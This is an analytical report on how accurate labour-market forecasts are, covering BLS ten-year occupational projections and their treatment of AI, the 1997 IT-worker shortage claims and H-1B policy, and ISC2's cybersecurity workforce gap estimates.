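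By the middle of the decade, the best-known forecast predicted a surplus rather than a shortage. William Massy and Charles Goldman, in *The Production and Utilization of Science and Engineering Doctorates in the United States* (1995), simulated the market field by field and found a considerable oversupply ahead in most fields. Their explanation, which the demographic studies lacked, was that universities admit graduate students partly to work on grant-funded research in the laboratory. When research funding grows, departments take on more students, who graduate some years later whether or not more professors are needed. The number of doctorates can therefore exceed academic demand for a long time.

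This fits the 1990s much better than a fixed number of doctorates per thousand 30-year-olds. But the National Research Council pointed out that Massy and Goldman had also left out wages and other market adjustments, so their predicted surplus was open to the same objection as Atkinson's predicted shortage. In 1999 the University of California found that newer projections were somewhat more optimistic than those made during the recession. Forecasters had predicted shortages when the market was strong and surpluses when it was weak, which suggests they were partly assuming that current conditions would continue.

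In 2000 the Council advised the NSF not to produce or sponsor "official" forecasts of supply and demand for scientists and engineers. It was concerned that people saw a connection between the agency's projections of shortages and its funding. It recommended that the NSF collect data, support research on methods, and get any forecasts it needed for its own policies from independent outsiders. It also advised against endorsing gap models, which could mislead unwary users about how the market would turn out. The Council suggested separating the agency's statisticians from its policy staff, much as Golladay had argued nine years earlier.

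The Council also wanted the NSF to serve students better. A student choosing a field needs a rough, up-to-date picture of the job market a few years ahead, which national totals for the next two decades do not provide. Faster data would also show whether the market was already correcting itself, in which case a new training programme might be unnecessary or might add to a glut. In a workforce study begun in 2000, the NSF's governing body, the National Science Board, accepted the limits of forecasting and wrote that existing models and data "do not support surgical interventions" in the workforce.

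## The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year occupational projections

The National Research Council advised the NSF to stop issuing official forecasts, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) still projects employment in every American occupation and now publishes new ten-year projections each year. Its record is a better guide to what such work can achieve than the famous failures are. The pipeline study became well known because it was wrong, whereas BLS projects about 800 occupations at a time and later scores most of those projections, including the ones that turned out as expected.

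### From the labour force to a single occupation

BLS first projects the labour force. It multiplies the projected population of each age, sex and race group by the share of that group it expects to be working or looking for work, then adds up the results (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, 1997, *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*). BLS then uses a model of the whole economy to project total output and total employment. It splits the output among about 300 industries, partly with an input–output table, which records what each industry buys from the others. To project each industry's employment, BLS divides the industry's output by its expected output per worker, then adjusts the industry figures so that they add up to the national total.

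The last step uses staffing patterns, the shares of an industry's workers who belong to each occupation. Employment in an occupation is the sum over all industries of

*employment = staffing share × (output / output per worker)*

Suppose a hypothetical industry produces $100 billion a year at $200,000 per worker, so it employs 500,000 people, and 2 percent of them, or 10,000, are researchers. Suppose also that BLS expects output of $150 billion in ten years at $250,000 per worker, which gives 600,000 workers. The projection is then 12,000 researchers, an increase of 20 percent, if the analyst expects the staffing share to stay at 2 percent, and 18,000, an increase of 80 percent, if the analyst expects it to rise to 3 percent.

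Errors in the early steps of a projection carry through to the occupational figures. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 shows that the Bureau projected employment 28 percent too low in transportation and warehousing and 58 percent too high in mining. Any projection for an occupation concentrated in those industries therefore started from a wrong total. BLS got the direction of change wrong in 5 of 16 major sectors, four of which grew when it had expected a decline. Its projection for healthcare and social assistance, where an ageing population drives demand, was only 3 percent too low. BLS did not evaluate its labour force and macroeconomic projections, the first two steps, for this decade, according to its *Projections Evaluations Homepage*.

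BLS projects the number of jobs, counting half-time and full-time posts equally, so its projections don't give full-time equivalents. They also don't include a range. In the 1980s BLS published high, moderate and low scenarios, but according to Fullerton and colleagues, people rarely used the alternatives, and for 1996–2006 the agency prepared only the moderate one.

### Why the projections cannot show a shortage

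BLS assumes that the economy will be at full employment in the target year, meaning that everyone in the projected labour force has a job, apart from the few who are between jobs, and employers have the workers they want. Its projections therefore cannot show a national shortage, and *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* answers "No" to the question of whether BLS projects shortages or surpluses.

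Some people infer a shortage from the projections by subtracting the projected growth of the labour force from the projected growth of employment and treating the difference as missing workers. BLS rejects this method because the labour force is measured in people and employment in jobs, and one person can hold two jobs.

The more common misuse is to subtract graduates from openings. BLS projects about 23,400 openings a year for data scientists over 2024–34. Only about 8,250 of these come from growth, which BLS expects to add 82,500 jobs over the decade. The other 15,000 or so replace people who change occupations or stop working. If universities awarded 12,000 data science degrees a year, the subtraction would give a "shortage" of 11,400 a year, or 114,000 over the decade.

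That number is meaningless because an opening in this sense is a hire that BLS expects an employer to make, so the projection already assumes that somebody will fill it. Many of those hired will be statisticians or programmers changing occupation, and others will have degrees in mathematics or computer science, which BLS also lists as routes into the job. An opening left by a data scientist who becomes a manager can be filled by a manager who becomes a data scientist, without involving a university. The Bureau's 1961 comparison of openings with degrees for the NSF had the same weakness. BLS now refuses to speak of shortages, which is an improvement.

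### Four decades scored

The projections can still be wrong about how many people will work in an occupation, and BLS checks this after the target year has passed. The results for four overlapping decades are below. The share error adds up the absolute errors in employment shares, now across all detailed occupations instead of the 22 major groups. The naive benchmark again holds shares constant.

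| Decade | Growth of total employment, projected and actual | Share error, BLS | Share error, naive | Occupations where BLS was closer | Occupations where the naive rule was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–16 | 10.4% and 3.6% | 14.5 | 15.8 | 461 | 298 |
| 2008–18 | 10.1% and 6.7% | 14.7 | 15.8 | 413 | 324 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% and 13.2% | 17.1 | 17.8 | 432 | 316 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% and 12.9% | 19.6 | 21.1 | 475 | 345 |

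BLS beat the naive benchmark every time, but only slightly. Its share errors were 4 to 8 percent smaller, and it was closer for 56 to 61 percent of occupations. Its error for 2024 was 19.6 points. That figure counts each misplaced job twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus, so BLS had about 9.8 percent of American jobs in the wrong occupation. The benchmark, which assumes that nothing changes, had about 10.6 percent in the wrong occupation.

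The errors in total growth were much larger relative to what BLS was trying to predict, and they went in both directions. BLS attributes the first error to the 2007–09 recession, which left employment below the full-employment level that its method assumes. It made the 2008–18 projections in the middle of that recession and expected a normal recovery, but the recovery was unusually slow. The next two projections were too low. Share errors don't include these misses because they measure only how jobs are distributed among occupations. A plan for a number of posts is subject to both kinds of error.

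BLS's scores for direction are less impressive than they look, and they do not all measure the same thing. In the evaluations for 2006–16 and 2008–18, BLS was right about growth or decline for 78 percent of individual occupations. The later scores, 77 percent for 2012–22 and 86 percent for 2014–24, are for broad groups of occupations, so these figures can't show whether the agency improved. In the latest evaluation, 86 percent means 19 of the 22 major groups, one more than BLS would have got right by projecting growth for every group. Even that lead is doubtful, because BLS also reports that it projected two declines and that four groups declined. With those counts, the number of groups it got wrong must be even, so the score should be 73, 82 or 91 percent. BLS does not explain the discrepancy. At best, it got two more groups right than it would have by projecting growth for all of them.

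Students and training agencies usually want to know which occupations will grow faster than the rest. BLS got this right for 57 percent of occupations in 2006–16 and 52 percent in 2008–18, when random guessing would have been right for about 50 percent. It got 67 percent right for 2012–22, but that figure is again for groups of occupations rather than individual ones.

The four evaluations in the table also provide less evidence than four independent ones would. The last two ten-year periods overlap by eight years, including the pandemic, so whatever made one projection wrong probably affected the other. *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005) makes the related point that earlier rounds of projections are not comparable enough for an analyst to describe an average one.

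### Computing, engineering and science

The three groups closest to AI research had different results. Each cell below gives the BLS error, then the naive error, in percentage points of total employment.

| Group | 2006–16 | 2008–18 | 2012–22 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 0.35, 0.53 | 0.51, 0.58 | 0.28, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.62 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.05, 0.11 | 0.06, 0.12 |
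| Life, physical and social science | 0.13, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.02 |

In the table's first two evaluations, each group's figure is the sum of the errors for its detailed occupations. In the last two, it is only the error in the group's overall share, so errors for individual occupations can cancel out. The fall in the engineering error from 0.29 to 0.05 is therefore not evidence of better forecasting. Comparing BLS with the benchmark within a single decade is still sound. BLS was more accurate than the benchmark in all four evaluations for computing and engineering, but less accurate in three of the four for science.

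The result for science is easier to explain. Scientists' share of employment barely changed between 2014 and 2024, so a forecast of no change was almost exactly right, and any adjustment was likely to make it less accurate. Both methods had very small errors. At the 2024 level of employment, an error of 0.03 percentage points is about 50,000 jobs in a group of roughly 1.6 million.

In computing, the same conversion gives an error of more than 750,000 jobs, or roughly one in seven of the people in the group. The benchmark assumes no change, so its error of 0.62 points is the amount by which computing's share of employment actually rose. BLS comfortably beat the benchmark with an error of 0.45 points, which means it had projected a rise of 0.17 points, about a quarter of the actual increase.

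The agency did best where a slow trend was already established. Its projection for the share of healthcare practitioners, such as doctors and nurses, was off by only 0.04 points, against 0.55 for the naive rule. It also predicted much of the continuing decline in factory work. For occupations that require a doctoral or professional degree, as a group, it did slightly worse than the naive rule in 2014–24, with an error of 0.42 points against 0.39.

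### The skilled jobs that BLS missed in the 1980s

BLS was already underestimating fast-growing skilled work in the early 1980s. In August 1981 it projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would account for 28 percent of employment growth between 1978 and 1990. Bishop and Carter (1991) showed in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, published in the Bureau's journal, that these jobs had accounted for 52 percent of growth by 1989. BLS had expected machine operatives, labourers, farm labourers and service workers to provide 34 percent of the growth, but they provided 9 percent. Some analysts had used the projections to argue that technology was shifting the economy towards low-skilled jobs.

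BLS made its largest error on managers. It expected their number to grow by 20 percent, but it grew by 57 percent, a difference of 3.4 million jobs. For professionals, the projection was 1.86 million jobs too low when compared with the household survey, in which people describe their own work, but the survey of employers showed no error for professional and technical jobs combined. The findings about managers and low-skilled work hold in both surveys.

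Bishop and Carter traced the errors to the staffing shares. For its projections to 1975, BLS extended the trends in each industry's staffing pattern between the 1950 and 1960 censuses. The average error across major occupational groups was 4.4 percent of the workers in the base year, 59 percent lower than the error from assuming that every group would grow at the same rate. By 1981 the agency had moved to a new survey of employers, but it had only one round of results for most states and industries. One round can't show a trend, so in most cases the analysts held the staffing shares constant. In the invented example above, whether the shares are held constant determines whether the forecast is 12,000 researchers or 18,000.

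Bishop and Carter extended the 1972–1980 trends in occupational shares to 1989. This method, which takes an afternoon, had an average error of 6.5 percent, about half the 13.3 percent for the BLS projections and the 13.6 percent for equal growth.

This comparison somewhat overstates the accuracy of the simple method. Blue-collar employment dips in recessions, so using data from 1980, a recession year, exaggerated the trend towards white-collar work. When Bishop and Carter corrected for the business cycle, which they considered the sounder approach, the error rose to 8.4 percent. They also relied on a consistent series of occupational data that BLS published only in 1984, so nobody could have run exactly this calculation in 1981. Even allowing for both problems, continuing the trend would probably have been much more accurate than holding the shares constant.

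Extrapolating from past trends fails when something new arrives. Businesses had bought only 600,000 microcomputers in total by the end of 1980, and earlier trends gave no sign of how the machines would affect clerical work. Bishop and Carter's extrapolation missed the slowdown in clerical jobs, as BLS had. In 1984, BLS analysts correctly expected word processors to reduce the number of typists, but they projected too small a decline, according to the introduction to Fullerton and colleagues' evaluation. BLS staff told Bishop and Carter that projecting a big change in staffing patterns felt like "going out on a limb". Forecasters who feel this way will tend to get the direction of a change right but underestimate its size, as BLS also did with computing thirty years later.

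### Growth categories and a harder benchmark

BLS publishes its projections for students in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. For many years, the handbook described each occupation's prospects with one of six phrases, ranging from "much faster than average", which meant growth of 31 percent or more over 1988–2000, to "decline". BLS's *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003) checked the phrases for 338 occupations.

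| Distance between projected and actual category | Occupations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 87 | 26% |
| One category away | 100 | 30% |
| Two away | 74 | 22% |
| Three away | 49 | 14% |
| Four away | 16 | 5% |
| Five away | 12 | 4% |

The last row covers occupations that the *Handbook* projected to grow much faster than average but that shrank, or the reverse. If all six categories were equally common and BLS had chosen among them at random, it would have been exactly right for 17 percent of occupations and within one category for 44 percent. The actual figures were 26 and 55 percent. This is only a rough yardstick because the categories were not equally common, but the *Handbook*'s phrases were less informative than a careers adviser might have supposed.

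The description of an occupation's growth in the *Handbook* can be wrong even when the projected number is fairly accurate. BLS projected 2.77 million truck drivers for 2000 and there were 3.07 million, an error of 10 percent. The description was "about as fast as average", but the occupation grew faster than that. A sensible standard, from the introduction to Fullerton and colleagues' evaluation, is that an error matters only if the user would have decided differently with a perfect projection. A 10 percent error in the number of truck drivers would change few people's plans, but a student who spent years training for one of the occupations in the last row might well have chosen something else.

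Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, reviewed the agency's record back to the time before 1960, when it based its statements about employment prospects mainly on informed judgement. This was an insider's review, as Rosenthal headed the projections office. It concluded that BLS had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. The later evaluations are consistent with this. Share errors rose from 14.5 points in 2006–16 to 19.6 in 2014–24, but the naive rule's errors rose too, so the later decades were harder to predict. The agency's lead over the naive rule did not grow.

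Constant shares are an easy benchmark, as Bishop and Carter's results imply. The economist Maxim Massenkoff set a harder one in a 2025 working paper, *How predictable is job destruction?*, which draws on the *Handbook*. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, summarize its finding that the government's forecasts were right about direction but added little to a straight-line continuation of past trends. If that is correct, most of the modest advantage in the official evaluations comes from knowing the trend, and the chain of labour force, output and industry models adds little to the accuracy of the occupational figures. The chain also keeps the figures for 800 occupations consistent with one another and with the size of the population.

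### The miss on data scientists

The most striking error that critics cite is for data scientists. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, reports that BLS projected 23 percent growth, while the actual increase was 553 percent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that for every 100 data scientists at the start, BLS expected 123 and there were 653, so the projected level was 81 percent too low.

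Probably only part of the 553 percent increase is real growth. CRE Daily's *Data Scientists Lead US Office Job Growth In 2024* reports nearly the same increase, 551 percent, for 2019–24 alone. If both figures are right, the occupation barely grew before 2019, even though employers were already looking for data scientists. More likely, many people were already doing this work under other titles, and statisticians began counting them as data scientists when the categories changed. BLS warns that changes in methods and classifications make detailed occupations hard to evaluate. Demand did grow strongly, and 23 percent was surely far too low, but 553 percent is not a sound measure of how wrong a hiring forecast can be.

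The example is still instructive for any new specialty. The occupation had 245,900 jobs in 2024, so a rise of 551 percent implies a little under 38,000 in 2019. The increase of about 208,000 jobs is roughly 0.12 percent of American employment, and an error of that size barely affects the share error for the whole economy. BLS can therefore score respectably overall and still be badly wrong about a small, newly named occupation.

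### How the current projections treat AI

BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), released on 27 August, covers 2025–35. It projects that total employment will grow 3.5 percent, from 170.3 to 176.2 million jobs, after growing 10.9 percent in the previous decade. The slowdown comes mainly from an ageing population, and AI contributes little to it.

Two assumptions limit how much AI can change these projections. The first is full employment. If AI doubled output per worker in every industry, total output in the BLS framework would double and the employment projections would stay the same. AI could shift jobs between industries or occupations by raising productivity unevenly, but BLS says it has no data to estimate the differences. The second assumption is that technology will advance at its historical pace. BLS argues that employers have usually taken a long time to integrate new technology,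 but concedes that if technology advanced much faster than before, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

Within these limits, analysts adjust the projections for individual occupations. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, they review published research, interview experts and change a projection only where the evidence is convincing. Most of the changes are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) illustrate this approach with case studies of occupations from the 2023–33 projections.

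The adjustments for 2024–34 were small:

| Occupation | Expected effect of AI | Projected change, 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | AI tools handle more of the work | −5.5% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | Software assesses photographs of damage | −5.1% |
| Medical transcriptionists | Speech recognition transcribes recordings | −4.9% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | AI reviews contracts and does research | +0.2% |
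| Interpreters and translators | Better machine translation | +1.7% |
| Medical records specialists | Faster coding, outweighed by demand for healthcare | +7.1% |

BLS projected that employment of medical transcriptionists, whose main task is turning speech into text, would fall by about 5 percent over ten years. The case of the typists suggests that such projected losses are more likely to be too small than too large.

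Massenkoff and McCrory, who work at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether the 2024–34 projections track actual AI use. They measured the share of each occupation's tasks for which people already use Anthropic's model Claude at work, giving more weight to fully automated use. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in that share. Computer programmers had the highest share, at 75 percent, which corresponds to about 4.5 points less growth over the decade than in an occupation where nobody uses Claude. An older measure, based on which tasks a language model could in theory speed up, had no relation to the projections. So BLS does expect AI to slow growth in the occupations that use it most, but only slightly.

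With the 2025–35 projections, BLS also began sorting occupations into four categories of exposure to AI, from "low" for firefighters to "very high" for web developers. The categories rank occupations by how much AI could do or already does of their tasks. BLS stresses that they are not forecasts, and an occupation with very high exposure may still grow.

BLS treats AI largely as a source of work for researchers. It projects 34.6 percent more data scientists by 2035 and 21.8 percent more computer and information research scientists, because it expects employers to need them to develop and apply AI. The second category, which had only 40,300 jobs in 2024, is probably the closest official one to alignment staff, whom BLS does not count separately. BLS includes the extra demand that AI creates in its projection, but assumes that researchers' output with AI's help will rise no faster than productivity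 has risen in the past. If AI systems take over much of the research, the number of researchers could fall well short of the projection, or exceed it if cheaper research leads companies to do much more of it, and the BLS method provides no basis for predicting which will happen.

Some of the uncertainty shows in how much the figures change from one year's projections to the next, even though consecutive projections, such as those for 2024–34 and 2025–35, share nine years.

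| Group | Projected growth, 2024–34 | Projected growth, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| Life, physical and social science | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Computing's projected growth rate fell from twice that of science to slightly below it. A university that had used the ranking of these three fields to set its student numbers would have had to reverse its plans within about a year.

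Unlike the BLS, the members of the public and invited forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* do not have to assume full employment when they estimate the effects of AI on American jobs. Their median forecast is that total employment will be 4 percent lower by 2035. Applied to the same 170 million jobs, that is nearly 13 million fewer jobs than the BLS projects. These forecasts have no track record yet, and they may be less accurate than the Bureau's. But the BLS model could project a fall of that size only if the labour force shrank, so its projected growth is not evidence against such a fall.

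## Shortages counted by asking employers: information technology and cybersecurity workers

The BLS does not publish estimates of how many workers an occupation lacks, so trade associations and professional bodies produce their own, usually by asking people in companies how many more staff they need. The best-known estimates cover information technology (IT) workers in the late 1990s and, more recently, cybersecurity workers. These surveys have an advantage over the demographic models of the 1980s because employers know their own vacancies. But the answers can include jobs that nobody has money to fill, and the total depends on how the surveyors extrapolate from a few hundred or a few thousand answers to a whole country or the world.

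### The missing IT workers of 1997

In February 1997 the Information Technology Association of America (ITAA), a trade association, reported that American companies had about 190,000 IT jobs they could not fill for lack of qualified people. In September the Department of Commerce cited the figure in *America's New Deficit: The Shortage of Information Technology Workers*. The report also compared BLS projections, which implied that employers would need 95,000 new programmers, systems analysts, and computer scientists and engineers a year from 1994 to 2005, with the 24,553 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences that universities had awarded in 1994. Two senior House Democrats asked Congress's auditor, the GAO, to check the analysis, and GAO's *Information Technology* (1998) describes serious weaknesses in it.

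The first was the response rate. ITAA received 271 replies from the 2,000 large and midsize companies it approached, about 14 percent. GAO wanted at least 75 percent before anyone generalised to the whole country, because companies with hiring trouble may be more willing to answer. Suppose half of the 2,000 companies had hiring trouble, and 22 percent of these replied but only 6 percent of the others did. The overall response rate would be 14 percent, and 79 percent of the replies would come from companies with hiring trouble. Commerce called the expectation of a higher response rate "unrealistic", according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy. That may be true, but it is a reason not to scale the answers up to the whole country. ITAA's second survey, carried out with Virginia Tech, had a response rate of 36 percent and produced a higher estimate, 346,000 vacancies, so non-response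 may not have been the main flaw.

The comparison with degrees was even weaker, because Commerce left out 15,187 computing qualifications below the bachelor's level, graduates in other subjects, and people retraining from other jobs. Only about a quarter of the people in computing jobs in 1993 had a degree in the field. Sargent, an analyst at the Commerce Department, later reported that the number of professional IT jobs rose from 1.2 million in 1990 to 2.5 million in 2000. That is an average of 130,000 a year, more than five times the number of computing graduates in 1994, so employers were hiring most of their new staff from sources that Commerce had not counted.

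Commerce's demand figure, by contrast, was too low. The BLS had projected 2.18 million jobs in the three occupations by 2005, but the government's household survey found 2.48 million people in roughly the same occupations by 1999. The two sources are not fully comparable, but demand clearly grew faster than the BLS had expected. Someone who checked only the demand figure would conclude that Commerce had been too cautious.

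When GAO sent its criticisms to Commerce, the department replied that its report did not conclude that a shortage existed. GAO thought readers could reasonably have drawn that conclusion from the report's title. GAO's objection was that Commerce had not shown there was a shortage, and it did not deny that there might be one.

### Pay and vacancies during the boom

Pay data moderately supported the claim. Commerce cited a survey in which network professionals' salaries rose 7.4 percent in a year. GAO responded that earnings in computing had grown no faster than those of other professionals between 1983 and 1997. A fourteen-year average can hide a recent shortage, as Arrow and Capron had argued about engineers, and later figures show pay growing somewhat faster. According to the National Research Council's *Building a Workforce for the Information Economy* (2001), pay after inflation rose 4.5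 percent a year for systems analysts and computer scientists and 3.8 percent for programmers from 1996 to 1999, compared with 3.2 percent for professionals in general. These figures exclude stock options, which were a growing part of pay at technology companies.

Immigration probably held pay down too. *Pathways to Adjustment*, a study of computer scientists and electrical engineers, finds that employment responded more strongly and wages less in the boom of the 1990s than in that of the 1970s, largely because employers could recruit from a growing pool of skilled workers abroad. Pay would also have grown modestly if these workers were arriving fast enough to relieve a real shortage, so modest growth doesn't prove that employers were exaggerating.

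To show how many vacancies ordinary turnover and growth produce, the National Research Council estimated the share of posts that are vacant at any one time as

*V = (T + G) × F*

*T* is the share of staff who leave in a year, *G* is the yearly growth of employment, and *F* is the average time it takes to fill a post, in years. Even with no growth, a company of 100 people that has 10 percent turnover and takes six months to fill each post has five empty posts on an average day. For companies outside the IT industry, the Council assumed turnover of 20 percent, growth of 8 percent and two months to fill a post, which gives a vacancy rate of about 5 percent. Silicon Valley's higher turnover and longer searches gave 11 percent, and a mixture of the two cases gave 6 to 7 percent.

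ITAA's 346,000 vacancies were about 10 percent of the 3.35 million core IT jobs it counted. Routine hiring in a fast-growing field could therefore account for more than half of the vacancies. The formula cannot be used to tell how much of the remainder was a shortage, because a shortage by itself raises *V* by lengthening the time it takes to fill a post.

ITAA's vacancy estimate also depended on its count of jobs, because it scaled its survey up to the whole workforce. According to a National Academies comparison of definitions, the household survey found only 2.36 million people in similar occupations in 1998. Applying the same 10 percent to that number gives about 100,000 fewer vacancies than ITAA estimated. By 2001 ITAA had widened its definition to include technical support, digital media and technical writing, and counted 10.4 million IT workers.

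### A gap that was always half

Starting in 2000, ITAA asked hiring managers how many IT workers they would need over the next 12 months and how many of those jobs would have no qualified applicant. Its president, Harris Miller, published the results.

| Year | Posts to fill | Expected to lack a qualified applicant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,608,499 | 843,328 | 52% |
| 2001 | 901,589 | 425,358 | 47% |
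| 2002 | 1,148,639 | 578,711 | 50% |

ADTmag's *Demand of IT Workers is Sliding* (2001) explains that the posts to fill included replacements for people who retired or changed jobs. The first column therefore does not measure growth. The last column shows that managers expected about half of their searches to fail, both at the height of the boom and in the slump that followed. Miller concluded that a lack of skills persisted whatever the level of demand. But since the share barely moved while the labour market changed so much, the question was probably measuring managers' general opinion of applicants, which is of little use for detecting a shortage.

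Hiring and dismissals in 2001 support this reading. By ITAA's own estimate, employers hired 2.1 million IT workers that year, more than twice as many as they had said they would need, and dismissed 2.6 million. Among programmers and software engineers, they hired about 309,000 and dismissed 487,000. These totals are rough, because ITAA derived its 2002 figures from telephone interviews with 300 managers. Mark (2003), in *Survey*, reported that planned hiring had fallen to 493,000 by the spring of 2003.

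### More visas, more students and the slump of 2001

The shortage claims had the most effect on immigration policy. The H-1B visa lets an American employer bring in a foreign graduate for a specialised job for up to six years. Congress had limited these visas to 65,000 a year, and employers reached the limit for the first time in 1997. Congress raised the limit to 115,000 for 1999 and 2000, and then, in October 2000, to 195,000 for the following three years (Wasem 2003, *Immigration*). Supporters of the increases argued that training Americans would take too long. Opponents answered that new graduates and retrained workers could fill the jobs, and that foreign recruitment would weaken the incentive to train them.

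The number of extra visas was large compared with the supposed deficit. In the 2001 fiscal year, the government approved about 163,000 petitions that counted towards the limit, and 55 percent of the newcomers worked in computing. That is about 90,000 people, nearly as many as the 95,000 workers a year that Commerce had compared with 24,553 graduates. They were entering a job market that had already begun to weaken, since the recession started in March 2001.

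Employers soon requested fewer visas. GAO's *H-1B Foreign Workers* (2003) reports that petitions counted towards the limit fell to 79,100 the next year, although the law allowed 195,000. In this respect, visas are a safer response to a doubtful forecast than new degree courses, because employers stop requesting them when they stop hiring. Workers already in the country still had to compete for fewer jobs. Zavodny (2003) found little evidence that areas with more H-1B applications had lower IT wages, but some sign that they had higher unemployment a year later.

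Students could not change their plans so easily. The number of new computer science majors at American universities with doctoral programmes doubled in 1997 and 1998, according to the Computing Research Association (CRA). Most of them would have graduated between about 2000 and 2002. In 2000, 1.7 percent of programmers were unemployed, less than half the national rate. Science and Engineering Indicators' *Unemployment rate, by occupation* (2006) puts the figure at 6.5 percent in 2002 and 6.7 percent in 2004, above the national rate in both years. Enrolment then fell sharply, by as much as half at some universities in the autumn of 2002, and Miller warned that this could cause a worse shortage than the one in 2000. This pattern is close to the cobweb that Freeman described for engineers.

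Employment fell less than the unemployment figures might suggest. In *An Overview of Past and Projected Employment Changes*, Sargent (2004) calculated that professional IT jobs fell by 5.0 percent between 2000 and 2002, compared with 1.7 percent for all jobs. Programming jobs fell by 13.8 percent, while jobs for network and data communications analysts grew by 11.9 percent. CBS News' *400K+ High-Tech Jobs Lost* reported that researchers working for a group of technology workers, using a narrower definition of the sector and a longer period, found a loss of 18.8 percent by April 2004. Employers and workers could each choose a definition that suited their case.

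The evidence on pay is mixed. Sargent found that average salaries rose in every professional IT occupation between 2000 and 2002. But *Information Technology Workers in the Digital Economy* (Cooke 2003) cites a private survey in which base pay fell by an average of 2.8 percent in 2002 and bonuses by 32 percent. Average salaries can also rise when companies dismiss lower-paid staff first. Starting salaries don't have this problem, and those of computer science graduates fell by 4.1 percent in 2003.

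Employers in the late 1990s were probably right that hiring was difficult, but wrong to treat the difficulty as a lasting shortage. The surveys of them were taken at a peak in the market, and Congress and students relied on the results to make commitments lasting three or four years.

### How ISC2 arrived at 4.8 million

ISC2, a nonprofit association that certifies cybersecurity professionals, has published the most quoted estimate of a shortage in any computing occupation. An early edition put the worldwide gap at almost three million on the basis of answers from about 1,500 people, according to ITPro's *Global cyber security skills gap widens to three million*. The last estimate appeared in ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024), which drew on 15,852 respondents. The association calculated it as follows:

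1. It asks people who work in security how many such staff their organisation has, and combines the answers with official counts of American businesses in each size band.
2. It sets the result beside other estimates, such as an adjusted BLS figure for security analysts and a continuation of its own earlier numbers. This gives the American workforce.
3. It uses the American figure as a baseline for other countries, most of which have no reliable count, together with international data on the number of businesses.
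4. It estimates in a similar way how many staff organisations require, and allows for the people who will enter and leave the field over the next 12 months.

The last step follows the formula

*gap = (staff required − current staff) − (entrants − leavers)*

ISC2 estimated the 2024 workforce at 5,468,173 and the gap at 4,763,963. These figures are less precise than they look, since most of each comes from extending American results to other countries. A more serious problem is that ISC2 included China and India in the gap but left them out of the workforce for lack of reliable data. One therefore cannot add the two figures or divide one by the other. Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need* did both, and reported that the workforce had to grow by 87 percent to 10.2 million.

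### Needed posts and funded posts

The larger problem is that ISC2 counts as "required" the staff that respondents think their organisation needs to be secure, whether or not it has the money to pay them. This is a need rather than a demand, in the terms of the toxicologist example at the start of this report. ISC2 itself wrote that the gap was not an estimate of job openings, and that hiring freezes and layoffs did not affect it because the need stayed the same.

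The two measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical country, organisations employ 1,000 security staff and say they require 1,500, but have budgets for 1,050. Over the next year, 120 people will enter the field and 40 will leave.

- By need, the gap is (1,500 − 1,000) − (120 − 40) = 420 people missing.
- By budget, it is (1,050 − 1,000) − (120 − 40) = −30, or 30 people too many.

If budgets now shrink to 950 posts and employers dismiss 50 people, the gap by need rises to 470 because the current staff is smaller. By budget, there are no new posts for the 80 newcomers or the 50 people dismissed.

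In 2024, ISC2's estimate of the cybersecurity workforce gap grew by 19 percent, while 37 percent of respondents reported budget cuts and 25 percent reported layoffs in their security teams. The world's cybersecurity workforce grew by only 0.1 percent, after growing by 8.7 percent the year before, and North America's shrank by 2.7 percent. Because the worldwide total hardly changed, layoffs cannot explain most of the rise in the gap. Respondents must have raised their estimates of how many workers they needed, or the figures for people entering and leaving the workforce must have changed. Respondents gave lack of budget as the main reason for being short of staff.

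Only 23 percent of the survey's respondents made final decisions about hiring, and another 26 percent belonged to a team that did, so it was also not quite a survey of employers. A security analyst may know better than the finance department what would make a company safe, but the finance department decides how many people the company employs. About a third of respondents spent less than half their week on security, so the figures count people rather than full-time equivalents.

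### Counting adverts

CyberSeek, a website that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helps to fund, counts online adverts for cybersecurity jobs over a year and compares the total with the number of people already employed in the field. Adverts reflect demand more closely than opinions about need do, because most employers advertise only when they expect to pay someone. In 2001, however, the National Research Council listed several reasons to distrust them. Some employers constantly advertise posts they may want to fill later, and others advertise posts that depend on funding they do not yet have. If five companies bid for the same government contract and each advertises for 20 people to carry it out, there are 100 adverts for 20 jobs.

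Adverts are also counted over a whole year, whereas a shortage is the number of posts empty at one time. In a workforce of one million with 20 percent turnover and no growth, employers will advertise 200,000 posts a year just to replace people who leave. If each search takes two months, about 33,000 posts are empty on an average day, and if most of the leavers have moved to another employer in the same field, there may be no shortage. Comparing the 200,000 adverts with the number of new graduates would repeat the Commerce Department's mistake of 1997.

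### ISC2 drops the gap

In December 2025 ISC2 left out its estimate of the workforce gap, for the first time according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains that respondents now consider missing skills a bigger problem than missing staff. The share reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44 to 59 percent in a year, while the share saying their team had the right number of staff rose from 30 to 34 percent. Reporting skills needs instead of a gap fits this evidence better, but skills needs are no easier to convert into a number of jobs, and 95 percent of respondents reported at least one.

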